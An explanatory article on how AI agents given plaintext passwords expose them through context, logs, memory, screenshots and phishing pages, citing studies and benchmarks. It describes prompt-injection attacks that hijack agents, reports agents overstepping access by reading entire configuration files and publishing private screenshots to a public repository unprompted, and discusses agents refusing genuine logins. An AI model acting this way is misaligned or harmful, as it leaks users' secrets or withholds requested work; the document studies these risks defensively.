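# Credential exposure when an AI agent types plaintext passwords

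## How an AI agent logs in with a password

An AI agent is a language model run in a loop by software that carries out the actions the model chooses, such as opening a page, clicking a button or filling in a form. This software, called the harness, also builds the model's input and keeps the records. Many of the tasks people give agents, such as renewing library books or paying a bill, require logging in to a website. The simplest way to log in is direct credential injection, which means giving the model the username and password as readable text so that it can type them into the form.

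Anthropic's *Computer use tool*, a guide for developers who let Claude models operate a desktop, recommends putting the username and password in the prompt between XML tags, and warns in the same passage that logins raise the risk from hostile text on the screen. Wang (2025), in *Closing the credential risk gap for AI agents using a browser*, describes agents that stop at a login page to wait for a human, and users who give them the password so the work can continue. Wang writes for 1Password, which sells a password manager as an alternative. 1Password (2026) calls handing over the password a common shortcut but gives no count. Malla and Siby (2026), in *From Monoliths to Swarms*, built a test system whose agents could access a Chrome profile containing the user's saved usernames and passwords, so the user didn't need to hand them over.

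### The agent loop

A language model only produces text, so the harness has to carry out actions for it. The harness sends the model the user's request and a list of available actions. The model replies with the name of an action and the details it needs. The harness performs the action in the browser and returns the result as text or a screenshot, which the model uses to choose its next action. The loop ends when the model replies with an ordinary text answer instead of an action. Anthropic's *Browser use tool* offers Claude 27 such actions by default, including `navigate`, `read_page`, `left_click` and `type`, and the developer's own software executes them all.

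The model keeps no memory between steps. Anthropic's interface is stateless by default, as Anthropic's *Using the Messages API* explains, so the harness sends the full conversation with every request, including the model's earlier actions, unchanged. Some services store the conversation themselves, so the harness sends only what is new, but the model still reads everything again. OpenAI, for example, bills for all the earlier input at each step, according to its guide to conversation state. The text and images the model reads to produce its next output make up its context window. A password that enters the conversation at the start therefore stays in the context window at every later step, unless the harness removes it.

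### One login, step by step

Ines, an invented library member, has an account at library.example with the username `ines` and the password `Tram"7 quay`. The quotation mark and the space are awkward but legitimate. NIST, the US standards institute, recommends in *Authenticator and Verifier Requirements*, part of its digital identity guidelines, that sites accept every printing ASCII character and the space. The password has eleven characters, which is long enough under those guidelines if the site also requires a second factor, but a password used alone must have at least fifteen. The steps below follow the format of Anthropic's browser tool, slightly simplified.

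Ines writes her request:

```
Renew my two overdue books at library.example
Username: ines
Password: Tram"7 quay
```

The model reads this and asks for two actions, one to open the login page and one to list what is on it:

```
navigate   {"url": "https://library.example/login"}
read_page  {"filter": "interactive"}
```

The harness performs both and returns text in which each element of the page has a label:

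```
navigated to https://library.example/login
textbox "Username" [ref_1]
textbox "Password" [ref_2]
button "Sign in" [ref_3]
```

Now the model fills in the form. It can request several actions at once, and the harness runs them in order:

```
left_click  {"target": {"type": "ref", "ref": "ref_1"}}
type        {"text": "ines"}
left_click  {"target": {"type": "ref", "ref": "ref_2"}}
type        {"text": "Tram\"7 quay"}
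left_click  {"target": {"type": "ref", "ref": "ref_3"}}
```

The backslash comes from JSON, the notation for the details of an action, which marks a quotation mark inside a text that way. The harness removes it and enters the eleven characters in the password field. It then reports back on each action. The reports on the two that concern the password might read:

```
clicked ref_2
typed: Tram"7 quay
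```

The repetition in the last line is realistic, because the sample code in Anthropic's documentation returns the typed text in the same way. According to the same page, however, a short acknowledgment is enough.

When the harness clicks the button, the browser sends the form to the library over an encrypted connection, in yet another spelling:

```
username=ines&password=Tram%227+quay
```

The library checks the password and answers with a session token, here a cookie, by which it will recognise this browser from now on:

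```
Set-Cookie: session=9f2c41d07be83a56; Secure; HttpOnly
```

The browser stores the cookie and attaches it to each later request. The next page shows "Signed in as ines", and the model looks for the overdue books.

The login no longer depends on the password, but the conversation still contains three copies of it: one in the user's request, one in the `type` action and one in the harness's report. If the whole errand takes ten requests to the model, the first two carry one copy each and the other eight carry three each, so the password is sent 26 times. If the harness reported only "typed", the total would be 18. The library should not have a readable copy, because NIST requires sites to store only a salted hash, the output of a one-way calculation that lets a site check a password without keeping it. But the conversation and any records of it kept by the harness or the model's provider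 can preserve the password in plain text.

### Password managers and ordinary programs

If Ines had run the errand herself, a password manager could have filled in the form. The manager keeps the password and the address library.example in encrypted storage and offers the password when the browser is at that address, so Ines doesn't have to read or remember it. If a phishing message lures her to a fake copy of the library's login page, the address doesn't match and the manager normally offers nothing.

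Password managers sometimes fill in credentials when or where they shouldn't. *LoginTrap* (2026), a study of phishing attacks on web agents, cites earlier research in which autofill exposed passwords without any action by the user, and in which browsers put sensitive values into fields that a page had hidden. But a manager only has to decide when and where to fill, while an agent must first judge whether its task requires going to a login page at all. With direct credential injection, the model makes both judgements, based partly on text that the page's owner wrote.

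NIST states that passwords are not phishing-resistant, whoever types them. Passkeys are phishing-resistant because each one is a pair of cryptographic keys made for a single site. Ganesan (2026) explains in *Agent Authenticator* that the browser, not the user, supplies the site's address, so a key made for one site will not work at another. But a passkey also requires a human gesture at every use, which an agent working alone cannot give.

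An ordinary program separates the secret from its instructions differently. A script that renewed Ines's books every month would contain a line such as `fill(password_field, secret)`. Here `secret` is a name for a value that the script fetches from a protected store when it runs and passes to the browser. The value doesn't affect what the script does next. Kenney, Ahmadi and colleagues (2026) write in *API Secrets Should Never Become Tokens in the LLM's Vocabulary* that conventional applications confine a secret to a secrets manager and a few trusted processes. They find that with an agent, copies can end up in many more places, including the conversation, execution traces, messages between agents and the answers users see.

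A language model has no equivalent of that variable unless the harness provides one. To type `Tram"7 quay` it must generate those characters, and to generate them it must first have read them. The password thus sits in the same stretch of text as the user's wishes and the contents of web pages, and all of it can affect what the model writes next. (A harness can let the model write a label instead and swap in the real value itself, which is how several of the alternatives to direct credential injection work.)

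### Passwords, session tokens and API keys

A password is a secret that the user usually chooses, and it works from any machine until someone changes it. It may stay the same for years, since NIST tells sites to require a change only when there is evidence of compromise.

NIST's *Session Management* requires the site to generate the session token in direct response to a login, make it at least 64 bits long and stop accepting it after a set time. The token is usually a cookie, which NIST considers suitable as a short-term secret but not as a means of proving who someone is. The model normally never sees the cookie because the browser holds it, and the HttpOnly flag hides it from scripts on the page. The browser still sends the cookie with each request to the site that the agent's clicks trigger.

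An API key is a string that a service issues to a program so that the program can call the service without a login page. Anthropic's API, for example, requires one in the header of every request. Ganesan calls API keys and access tokens bearer secrets, meaning that a thief who copies one to another computer can do everything with it that its owner could. An ordinary session cookie is also a bearer secret while it remains valid.

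Much of the research on agents and credentials concerns API keys and only partly applies to passwords. A harness can add an API key to a request header without involving the model, but a password goes in a field on a web page, which is where the model works.

The word "session" can refer to the agent's run or to the website's login, which are separate. OpenAI's guide to computer use warns developers that continuing a conversation with the model does not restore a browser session or a login. Ending the agent's run does not log anyone out of the library.

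### Exposure, leak and misuse

A password is exposed when a copy of it exists where someone or something that does not need it could read it. The line `typed: Tram"7 quay` exposes the password as soon as the harness writes it, even if nobody ever reads it.

A password leaks when it reaches a party not entitled to it. If the agent types Ines's password into a page that imitates the library's, the password has leaked, perhaps before anyone clicks "Sign in", because a page's scripts can read a field as it is filled in. OpenAI's guide accordingly counts typing sensitive information into a form as transmission, and lists transmission among the actions the user should confirm.

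Misuse means using the login for something the user did not ask for, and it can happen even when the password stays safe. Ganesan's list of incidents includes examples of both misuse and leaks. In 2025, a malicious entry in a public issue tracker on GitHub, the code-hosting site, led an agent to read private repositories and publish their contents. The agent misused its access, and the attack did not depend on stealing its access token. In 2026, a crafted title on a proposed code change hijacked several coding agents and made them leak the repository's secrets.

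### Prompt injection

Both incidents began with prompt injection, which is text in a page, email or file that the model treats as an instruction although the user did not write it. The loop makes this possible because Ines's request and the library's web pages reach the model as text in one context window, and the model has to work out which parts are instructions. A reader's comment on a book page might say that the session has expired and that the username and password must be entered in a form at another address. A person would probably find that odd in a book review, but a model may comply. Kenney and colleagues trace the first demonstrations against real applications to work by Greshake and colleagues in 2023, and cite a 2024 benchmark of ten defences that found none of them robust. Anthropic has since trained its models to resist such text and runs classifiers that scan what the browser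 returns. However, it still says in its documentation that Claude sometimes follows instructions on a page even when they conflict with the user's, and advises developers to keep the model away from sensitive data.

### The five stages of exposure

Kenney and colleagues describe a chain of five stages, from someone supplying a secret to the harm that may follow. They had API keys and tokens in mind. The table applies the chain to Ines's password and shows what would change if the model never received it.

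| Stage | With direct credential injection | If the model never receives the password |
|---|---|---|
| Introduction | Ines writes the password in her request | Disappears |
| Propagation | The context window, history, logs and memory stores gain copies | Disappears |
| Trigger | Planted text or a plain mistake prompts the model to disclose or misuse the password | Remains, but the model has no password to disclose |
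| Execution | The login permits reading, changing or deleting things in the account | Remains |
| Persistence | The password works elsewhere after the run has ended | Remains for copies from other sources |

Introduction and propagation are, in the paper's phrase, "eliminable by construction", but only if the secret stays out of everything the model can see and everything the agent's code can read while it runs. A password left out of the request can still reach the model through the screen. For example, NIST encourages sites to offer a button that displays the password during entry, and a screenshot taken at that moment would put the password in the context window. OpenAI tells developers in its guide to keep credentials out of both page text and screenshots.

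The paper's text lists persistence among the stages that a vault does not address by itself. A vault is a separate store that supplies credentials without showing them to the model. Yet the paper's threat table lowers the score for replaying a long-lived token from 20 to 8 out of 25 once a vault is in place. These assessments can both be true if the vault prevents new copies of the secret but cannot make it expire sooner or recall existing copies. For Ines, this would mean that this month's errand leaves nothing behind to steal, but a password she pasted into a chat last spring still opens the account.

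The scores are judgements of likelihood and impact made by employees of Corvic AI, whose vault they were assessing. To their credit, they still give the remaining risks substantial scores. The score for indirect prompt injection falls only from 25 to 12, because the attacker wants to influence the agent's actions and doesn't need the secret to do so. The score for excessive permissions barely falls, from 20 to 15.

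*The Agent Clicks Approve* (2026) tested whether planted text on a web page could get a logged-in browser agent to authorise access that the user's task had never mentioned. The researchers told one model, Claude Haiku 4.5, that only the user's task could authorise such access, but 7 of 10 attacks still succeeded. When software on the website's side instead checked each request against what the task had named, none of 70 attacks succeeded, although the agent sent the unwanted request every time.

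## Where copies of the password are kept

The conversation contains three copies of Ines's password. The harness and the model's provider may both save the conversation, and the agent may pass parts of it to other programs. The table lists where the password can end up.

| Place | Who or what can read it | How long it stays |
|---|---|---|
| Context window | The model | Until the run ends or the harness removes the text |
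| Saved conversation | Ines, and anyone with access to her account or to the harness's storage | Until someone deletes it |
| Trace or action log | Staff of the company that runs the agent, and any outside logging service | As long as the company's log settings allow |
| Error report | Developers, and often an outside monitoring service | As long as that service's settings allow |
| Long-term memory | The model in later tasks, and anyone who can open the store | Until someone deletes the entry |
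| Message to another agent | The other agent, and anyone who reads its logs | As long as that agent's context and logs last |
| Screenshot | Anyone who can open the image | Until someone deletes every copy |
| Provider's servers | The provider's automated systems and sometimes its staff | From days to years |
| Model weights | Anyone who gets the model to reproduce the password | As long as anyone runs the model |

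### Counting the copies

A password in the first message of a 30-step task goes to the model 30 times, once with each request. Developers often keep a trace, a step-by-step record of the agent's run, to find out why a task failed. If the trace records every request in full, it stores the password 30 times.

Ines's errand produces more copies than that, because from the third request onwards the conversation holds two further ones. For a run of *n* requests, the number of copies sent is

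*n* + 2(*n* − 2) = 3*n* − 4

which agrees with the 26 for her ten requests and gives 86 for a run of 30. A trace that also records the model's replies has one more, from the reply in which the model typed the password. If the harness recorded only what was new at each step, the trace would hold three copies however long the errand took.

These copies are hard to find afterwards because different formats write the password differently. A search for `Tram"7 quay` in a trace stored as JSON would find nothing, because JSON writes it as `Tram\"7 quay`. Some logs wrap one JSON text inside another, which turns it into `Tram\\\"7 quay`. A record of the browser's traffic would contain the form-encoded version, `Tram%227+quay`.

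### Three kinds of model memory

When people ask whether a model will "remember" a password, they may mean in its context window, in saved notes that it reads in later tasks, or in its weights.

The password stays in the context window as long as the message in which Ines wrote it. When a long conversation no longer fits, many harnesses replace the older messages with a summary that the model writes. The summary may omit the password, or may keep it because login details look useful for the remaining work. A new conversation starts with an empty context window, so the model does not have the password unless something puts it back.

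Some agents save notes during one task and load them into the next, so a long-term memory store can carry a password between tasks. If an agent saved Ines's library login, she wouldn't have to type it next month, but the password could also end up in the context window of an unrelated task. Kenney and colleagues include vector stores among the places where secrets accumulate. A vector store is a database that retrieves saved text by similarity of meaning, so a question about library opening hours might bring up the note with the password.

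Coding agents have a simpler form of long-term memory, an instruction file in the project folder such as `CLAUDE.md` or `AGENTS.md`. The agent reads it at the start of every run. Developers are supposed to use it for conventions and background, but the security company Radware found credentials there too. Its report *The New .env* points out that a secret in such a file goes straight into the agent's context, and that most security scanners do not yet check these files.

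OWASP, a foundation that publishes widely used lists of software risks, has a top ten for the Model Context Protocol, a standard for connecting models to outside tools. Kenney and colleagues summarize its MCP01 entry as covering hardcoded credentials, long-lived tokens, and secrets that remain in a model's memory or in protocol logs. An attacker can recover them by prompting the model to recall them or by reading the logs.

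Typing a password into a form does not change the model's weights, which are the numbers that training adjusts. But if the provider later trains a new model on the conversation, that model may be able to reproduce the password for strangers. Kenney and colleagues cite several studies in which models produced secrets they had memorised from training data. Ines could not delete the password from a model's weights as she could delete a note or a conversation, so she would have to change it at the library.

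### What the provider keeps

How long the model provider keeps the password depends on the product and the user's settings. The periods below come from providers' 2025 terms. Providers revise these terms often, so some periods may have changed.

Anthropic's consumer terms of August 2025 let users of its Free, Pro and Max plans choose whether it may train models on their conversations. If a user agrees, Anthropic keeps the data for up to five years; otherwise, it keeps the data for 30 days. It does not use deleted conversations for future training. Businesses and developers who use its API have separate terms, which exclude training by default.

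OpenAI stated in early 2025 that it might keep deleted conversations and screenshots from Operator, its first browsing agent, for up to 90 days, compared with 30 days for ordinary ChatGPT conversations. OpenAI could train on individual users' conversations unless they opted out. It excluded API traffic from training by default and normally kept it for up to 30 days to look for abuse.

Google deleted activity in its Gemini apps after 18 months by default, or after 72 hours if the user had turned off activity saving. But if a human reviewer had seen a conversation, Google could keep it for up to three years, even after the user deleted it. Google's privacy notice warned people not to enter confidential information that they would not want a reviewer to see, which would include a library password.

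These terms cover only the provider's own copy. Suppose Ines uses a start-up's agent that calls Claude through the API. Anthropic may delete its copy within weeks while the start-up keeps a full trace for years under its own privacy policy.

### Action logs and error reports

An action log is shorter than a trace. It typically has one line for each thing the agent did:

```
14:02:11  type  {"text": "Tram\"7 quay"}  ok
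```

Support staff who investigate a failed renewal next week will see the password whether they want to or not.

Errors can add copies in places that the developer never planned. If the library's page freezes while the harness is typing, the browser software may produce a message that includes the details of the failed action:

```
TimeoutError: type(text='Tram"7 quay') exceeded 5000 ms
```

The harness passes the error message to the model so that it can try again, which adds another copy of the password to the conversation. Many developers also send errors automatically to a monitoring service run by another company. Even if a trace never leaves the start-up's own servers, an error report can send the password to a business that Ines has never heard of.

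In Kenney and colleagues' threat table, a vault lowers the score for leaks through error reports and telemetry (the operating data that software collects about itself) from 16 to 8 out of 25, so some risk remains. They advise developers to remove authorization headers, cookies and signed web addresses from telemetry as well, because each can give access to an account without a password.

### Messages between agents

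In some systems, a coordinator agent reads the user's request and delegates parts of it to worker agents. If one worker logs in to the library while another checks the opening hours, only the first needs the password. But the coordinator can most easily explain the job by sending both workers Ines's whole request, including the password.

*AgentLeak* (El Yagoubi, Badu-Marfo and Al Mallah, 2026) measured how often agents pass on more than they should. The researchers wrote 1,000 healthcare, finance, legal and corporate tasks, such as scheduling a patient's follow-up appointment. Each task came with typically 29 private facts, of which the agents needed about three. Five models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, did each task once as a single agent and once as a coordinator with a worker. The researchers counted a leak when a fact that the task didn't require appeared in the final answer,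 in a message between the agents or in their shared memory. Many of these cases were exposures rather than leaks in the strict sense, since both agents worked for the same user.

With two agents, the final answer contained an unnecessary private fact in 27.2% of runs, compared with 43.2% for a single agent. The messages between the agents contained one in 68.8% of runs, and the shared memory in 46.7%. In 41.7% of runs, the messages or the memory contained one but the final answer did not, so a developer who checked only the final answer would have judged those runs safe.

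Messages contained unnecessary facts in 69.3% of the runs without an attack and 66.3% of those with the strongest attacks. The rate varied much more between models, from 28.1% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet to 96.2% for Mistral Large.

El Yagoubi and colleagues also examined what the agents sent to outside tools and left in the logs, using a smaller sample of 100 tasks per model. Depending on the model, agents sent unneeded private facts to a tool in 62% to 86% of tasks. The rates for logs were higher. Claude 3.5 Sonnet sent such facts to a tool in 74% of tasks and left them in the logs in 85%.

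The researchers explain the gap by the model's reasoning, the working text that it writes before it acts, which ended up in the logs. A model can mention a fact in its reasoning and then decide not to send it anywhere. In Ines's case the reasoning might read:

```
The user's password is Tram"7 quay. I will enter it in ref_2.
```

The second sentence would have been enough. If the harness stores the reasoning or returns it to the model at later steps, it creates further copies of the password.

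The percentages in *AgentLeak* don't carry over to passwords. None of the private facts was a login password, and the five models are old by now. A bigger problem is that 184 of the 226 leaks that the researchers sorted by type were paraphrases, which another model had to identify. Only 18 were word-for-word copies of marker strings that the researchers had planted. A message that a patient "is being treated for diabetes" discloses the diagnosis without quoting the medical record, but someone logging in as Ines needs the exact eleven characters of her password. The study is good evidence that agents pass private text to each other without an attacker's help, but weak evidence of how often they would pass on a password.

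### Program output that returns to the context

Agents often run programs as well as click on pages. The harness starts each program and adds all of its printed output to the conversation, where the output stays for the rest of the run.

Suppose a developer writes a script that logs in to the library, and adds a line to check that it works:

```
print("logging in:", user, password)
```

A script may fetch Ines's password from a protected store, as an ordinary program should, and then print it in a message. When a developer runs the script on their own computer, the message scrolls off the screen, but when an agent runs it, the message becomes part of the model's context window. The model can therefore read the password even if Ines never gave it to the agent.

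In *How Your Credentials Are Leaked by LLM Agent Skills* (2026), Chen, Zhang and colleagues studied this problem in skills, which are packages of written instructions and scripts that people download to teach an agent a new task. They randomly sampled 17,022 of 170,226 skills from SkillsMP, a public marketplace. An automatic search of the instructions and code flagged 3,156 that seemed to handle credentials unsafely.

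The researchers then ran these skills in isolated containers with Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, and supplied fake credentials, each with a marker that linked it to one skill. They ran every skill three times on an ordinary task and three times on a task with a planted request for the credentials. This left 1,427 skills with suspicious behaviour. Three of the researchers reviewed these by hand and judged 907 harmless, 437 careless and 83 malicious. The 520 careless or malicious skills made up 3.1% of the sample.

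The 437 careless skills had 1,371 faults. Of these, 1,007 (73.5%) involved output that contained sensitive values, mostly debugging messages that developers had forgotten to remove. For example, a Google Workspace skill printed the user's access tokens. Anyone who could send the agent a question, or plant an instruction where it would read it, could then ask it for the tokens.

In another 249 faults, developers had written credentials directly into the code or its documentation. In 110 cases the skill passed a credential unsafely, for example in the command that starts a program. Other programs on the same computer can read such commands, and a harness that logs them keeps a copy. The remaining five faults involved leftover files, such as a private key that one skill wrote to a temporary folder that every user of the computer could open.

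Chen and colleagues report that 466 of the 520 skills (89.6%) were exploitable "during normal execution". That description is too strong for many of them. In the researchers' own classification, 283 of the 520 (54%) exposed credentials in at least two of the three ordinary runs. The other 237 exposed credentials when they processed planted text, but in at most one ordinary run. "Exploitable" also covers cases where a secret only entered the context window and an attacker would still have to extract it.

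Most of the secrets in the study were API keys and tokens. The fake credentials imitated keys for services such as OpenAI and Amazon's cloud. Among the real credentials written into code, 63% were API keys, tokens and OAuth credentials (which let one service act for a user at another), and 19.7% were passwords and similar secrets. Chen and colleagues did not test passwords that a model types into a web page. But the harness returns a program's output to the model whatever kind of secret it contains, so a printed password would also reach the model.

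The study also found that, after the researchers alerted the developers, credentials that had disappeared from the original code repositories remained in more than 50 forks. Forks are independent copies made by other people, so deleting the original does not affect them.

### Approved commands and configuration files

Claude Code normally asks the user before it runs a command on their computer. One of the possible answers is "Yes, and don't ask again". It then saves a rule in a settings file in the project folder, so that it can recognise the command next time. According to TechSpot's *Claude Code's "don't ask again" button is leaking passwords and API keys* (2026), the rule is often the entire command, word for word. If Ines's library offered a program for use in a terminal, the agent might propose this:

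```
library login --user ines --password 'Tram"7 quay'
```

With one click, Ines would approve the command and save her password in a settings file. Programmers routinely publish project folders on GitHub, and the settings file can be published with them.

According to Reed (2026) in *SecBlog Weekly 011*, the security company Apiiro searched public GitHub repositories for such files in early November 2026 and found 104,185 copies, of which 1,122 contained secrets. These held 1,379 different secrets, including 379 database passwords. When Apiiro added older versions of the files, shared settings files and saved transcripts of agents' conversations, the total rose to 2,539 secrets in 1,994 repositories.

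Apiiro counted a string as a secret if it either had the format of a known provider's key or was a password next to a public server address, and an AI reviewer agreed that it was real. It did not try any of the secrets, so some may have been out of date. One organisation that Apiiro contacted confirmed that its key still worked.

The risk grows with use because every approval can add a line to the file. Cornelißen (2026), in *Claude Code speichert Passwörter in Freigaben*, reports that one in ten files larger than 8 kilobytes contained a real secret, compared with fewer than one in 500 files under 500 bytes. Apiiro reproduced the behaviour with recent models such as Opus 5.5 and Fable 5.1. A better model doesn't help because the harness, not the model, saves the command.

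Anthropic and Apiiro disagree about how the files become public. According to Anthropic's documentation, Claude Code tells Git, the program that tracks changes to the project, to ignore the settings file. But TechSpot explains that this instruction is stored in the configuration of the developer's own computer and is not copied with the project to another machine. Boris Cherny of the Claude Code team said the cases arose when people created the files by hand and checked them in, while Apiiro reports that Claude Code often commits changes to the file without the user doing anything. A user filed a bug report about the problem in August 2025, but Anthropic's repository automatically closed that report and later ones after 60 days without activity.

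Two widely used scanners that look for secrets in code, gitleaks and TruffleHog, caught most of these, but both missed 215. TechSpot calls this close to one in five, based on a total of about 1,100, which matches the number of files in Reed's account. As a share of the 1,379 secrets, it would be closer to one in six.

Credentials can leak through package registries as well as GitHub. An earlier scan looked at about 46,500 packages on npm, a registry from which programmers download JavaScript code. TechTalks' *Claude Code is leaking API keys into public package registries* (2026) reports that 428 of the packages contained the same settings file, and that 33 of those files had live credentials. That is about one in 13, compared with about one in 93 in Apiiro's search, though the two companies looked at different collections and may have counted differently.

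An agent can also collect passwords that nobody gave it. In *'I leaked secrets'*, Udinmwen (2026) describes a coding assistant that could not find its configuration file during a routine code review, so it read all the variables on the computer, including live passwords. The assistant also read entire configuration files in ten sessions, exposing production passwords and tokens for a personnel system. It probably needed only a setting or two, but each time it read a whole file, every secret in that file entered the context window and could spread from there like a password a user had typed.

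The harness may also upload files without a request from the model. Sonar's *Your secrets are leaking to AI coding agents* describes how a researcher put a test API key and a test database password in a configuration file, then recorded the network traffic of Grok Build, a coding agent from xAI. Grok Build uploaded the whole code repository to cloud storage, and both secrets were readable in the traffic.

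### Screenshots

A screenshot will contain the password if the login page displays it during entry or if the image shows the chat window with Ines's original request. A trace stores the image as a long string of encoded data, so searching the trace for the password won't find this copy.

Images can be exposed more widely than the trace. *PixelLeak*, a study by the security company Glow, found more than 13,000 internal images from over 300 organisations that coding agents had published on GitHub. Developers had asked the agents to attach pictures of a finished change for colleagues to review. GitHub lets people attach images in the browser, but the agents used its command-line tool, which could not do this, so many uploaded the images to a public repository instead.

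Glow reproduced the behaviour with Claude Code and the Opus 5 model, in a private project for a Minesweeper game. The agent reasoned that reviewers could not see images from a private repository, so it created a public one. Nobody had attacked it or told it to publish anything. Within a week, more than a dozen agents at one software company had saved the workaround as a skill and were reusing it for every task. They uploaded over a thousand screenshots and recordings of the company's product.

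The published images included customers' billing records and screens from an internal system for moving money. Glow does not say how many showed passwords. It warns companies not to rely on scanners, because they "read text, not pixels". A scanner could convert each image to text, but it would have to find the image first. In 93% of the cases, at least some images were in a repository that an employee had created under their own username, outside the company's GitHub organisation.

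## How agents hand passwords to the wrong site

An agent can expose Ines's password much faster by typing it into the wrong form than by leaving a copy in a log, which does no harm until someone finds it. The model writes the text of a `type` action just as it writes an answer to the user, so an agent that holds a password also decides who receives it.

That decision is spread across several actions. The `type` action that gave Ines's password to the library didn't name a recipient. The harness types into whichever field the last click selected on the open page. An earlier step, such as following a link, determines which page is open, and that step may have had nothing to do with passwords.

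### What the agent has to compare

Suppose Ines writes "Renew my overdue books, the link is in the library's email" and adds her username and password. The email is a forgery, and the link leads to this page:

```
navigated to https://library.example.renewals.test/login
textbox "Username" [ref_1]
textbox "Password" [ref_2]
button "Sign in" [ref_3]
```

The form has the same labels as the real one, and only the address differs. Whoever registers a domain controls every address that ends in it, so this page belongs to the owner of `renewals.test`, who can add `library.example` in front of that name for free.

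To catch a forged page, the agent has to identify the service the page appears to belong to, find that service's real address, and compare it with the page's address. It also has to check that the page's address begins with `https`, which means the connection is encrypted and the browser has checked the server's certificate for that domain.

The agent can go wrong at each point. It may trust the logos and wording, which anyone can copy. It may read the address from the left and stop at `library.example`. Ines named the library's site in her first request, so the agent could compare the page with it, but this time she has only mentioned an email. Even with all the information, the agent may never make the comparison, because the user asked it to log in and it has found a login form.

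The fake page asks for a username and a password, as the genuine page does. It contains no instruction to ignore Ines or do anything unusual, so there is no planted instruction for a model to recognize, even if it has learned to disregard them.

The browser may not help either. *ReDence* (2026) describes a system for finding scam websites. Of the sites it found, Microsoft SmartScreen at first recognised 15.2%, and Norton Safe Web, the best of the four widely used protections tested, recognised 20.1%. An agent that assumes a site is safe when no warning appears would trust about four in five of these sites.

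### The same login at a genuine and a false address

In *CredLeakBench*, Ahmed, Fioresi and colleagues (2026) tested how well agents tell such pages apart. They invented 15 services, including banks, shops and health portals, and ran login pages for them on a closed test system. They paired each phishing test with a genuine login test that had the same service and style of request but used the service's real address. They counted a leak only when some of the user's account data reached the false page, whatever the agent said about it. They counted a genuine login as refused when the agent submitted no form, whether or not it explained why.

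In the directed tests, the user gave the agent a link and asked it to log in. Of these links, 256 were phishing and 256 were genuine. In the inbox tests, the agent had the login details for all of the user's accounts and had to sort the user's email. Nobody asked it to log in, but one message called for a login. That message was phishing in 128 tests and genuine in 128. Every model went through both sets of tests three times.

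| Model | Directed: leaked | Directed: genuine logins refused | Inbox: leaked | Inbox: genuine logins refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 19.9% | 13.7% | 1.8% | 63.8% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 31.2% | 6.6% | 1.8% | 88.3% |
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | 40.6% | 0.1% | 9.4% | 54.7% |
| GPT-5-mini | 45.8% | 12.5% | 14.1% | 43.8% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 49.9% | 9.4% | 20.3% | 59.4% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 66.5% | 2.7% | 40.1% | 44.3% |
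| Llama-3.1-8B | 76.7% | 12.8% | 41.4% | 45.3% |

When the user asked the agent to log in, even the best-performing model entered data on a fake page in about one in five tests. Some fake pages led to a second page with a form for identity or financial details, and agents that had already logged in on the first page filled out the second too.

The directed tests were harder than most real logins in one respect. Half of them gave the agent no official address to compare with, and because the services don't exist, no model could have learned their addresses in training. An agent can be suspicious of a misspelt name, but without an official address it could not tell whether an invented bank really used `kestrel-credit.example` or `kestrel-credit.invalid`. A model at least has a chance of knowing the real address of a famous brand such as Amazon, whose login Malla and Siby faked for one of their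 experiments.

### Which signs agents miss

Ahmed and colleagues gave the false pages eight signs of fraud. The table shows what each sign would look like for Ines's library, with leak rates from the directed tests.

| Sign | Example | Sonnet 5 | Opus 4.8 | GPT-5-mini |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No encryption | `http://library.example` | 87.5% | 90.6% | 87.5% |
| Wrong ending | `https://library.invalid` | 34.4% | 43.8% | 40.6% |
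| Number instead of a name | `https://203.0.113.122` | 6.2% | 34.4% | 37.5% |
| Page and address name different services | The library's page at a school's address | 15.6% | 25.0% | 37.5% |
| Real name placed under another domain | `https://library.example.renewals.test` | 9.4% | 21.9% | 37.5% |
| Look-alike character | A Cyrillic "а" in "library" | 0.0% | 15.6% | 37.5% |
| Misspelling | `https://libary.example` | 6.2% | 9.4% | 37.5% |
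| Certificate warning | A warning page before the login form | 0.0% | 9.4% | 56.2% |

Opus 4.8 and Sonnet 5 caught most misspellings and most or all of the look-alike characters, which people find hard to spot. GPT-5-mini leaked passwords at the same rate for five of the eight warning signs. This suggests that the request and the system prompt affected whether it checked the address more than the address did.

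The worst results came from pages at the correct name but without encryption. Ahmed and colleagues count these as leaks because only the encrypted version of a site may receive the password. This failure is milder than the others because the password goes to the library's own address. A stranger can obtain it only by monitoring the connection or impersonating the library's site, as someone who controls a café's wireless network could. Without these cases, the directed leak rate would be about 10% instead of 20% for Sonnet 5, and about 23% instead of 31% for Opus 4.8. It would hardly change for the weaker models.

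### Giving the agent the official address

Some agents received the official address and an instruction to compare it with the page's domain and enter nothing if the two differed. In the directed tests, this cut GPT-5-mini's leak rate from 71.9% to 22.4%. It also cut the share of genuine logins the model refused from 25.0% to 1.6%, since an agent that knows the right address can confirm that the site is genuine. Opus 4.8's leak rate fell from 46.9% to 12.0%, and its refusal rate fell from 18.8% to zero. Five of the seven models improved on both measures. Llama-3.1-8B, a small model from 2024, still leaked in 71.9% of tests and refused three times as many genuine logins as before.

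Vague advice helped much less. When a system prompt told the agent to act safely and use good judgement, GPT-5-mini still leaked passwords 70.3% of the time, and Opus 4.8 leaked them 53.6% of the time, slightly more often than without the advice.

Most of the remaining leaks in the two Claude models probably came from unencrypted pages, which made up 12.5% of the phishing tests. When given the official address, Sonnet 5 leaked in 12.5% of tests and Opus 4.8 in 12.0%, about what one would expect if both caught every false domain but overlooked the lack of encryption. The models had followed their instruction to compare domains, and on the unencrypted pages the domains matched. A better rule would require both the protocol and the domain to match `https://library.example`.

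In other tests the agent had a tool that compared an address with the official one. The results were similar to those with the instruction, although Gemini 3.6 Flash and Qwen3.5-9B leaked clearly less with the tool. The agent still had to decide to use the tool and act on its output.

### The price of caution

An agent that never logs in anywhere never leaks a password, so a leak rate means little without the refusal rate next to it. Ahmed and colleagues combine the two into a measure called balanced accuracy:

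balanced accuracy = ((1 − leak rate) + (1 − refusal rate)) / 2

An agent scores 50% if it either refuses every login or accepts every login. In the directed tests, Opus 4.8 scored 81.1%. In the inbox tests its leak rate fell to 1.8%, but it refused 88.3% of genuine logins, so it scored only 54.9%. GPT-5-mini had the highest inbox score, 71.1%, although it leaked passwords in one out of seven phishing tests.

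Whether the Opus result is a failure depends on what the user wants from an inbox agent. This user had asked the agent to sort email, and many people would rather be told about a bill than have an agent log in and deal with it. But the same behaviour is useless to Ines if she wants her books renewed while she sleeps.

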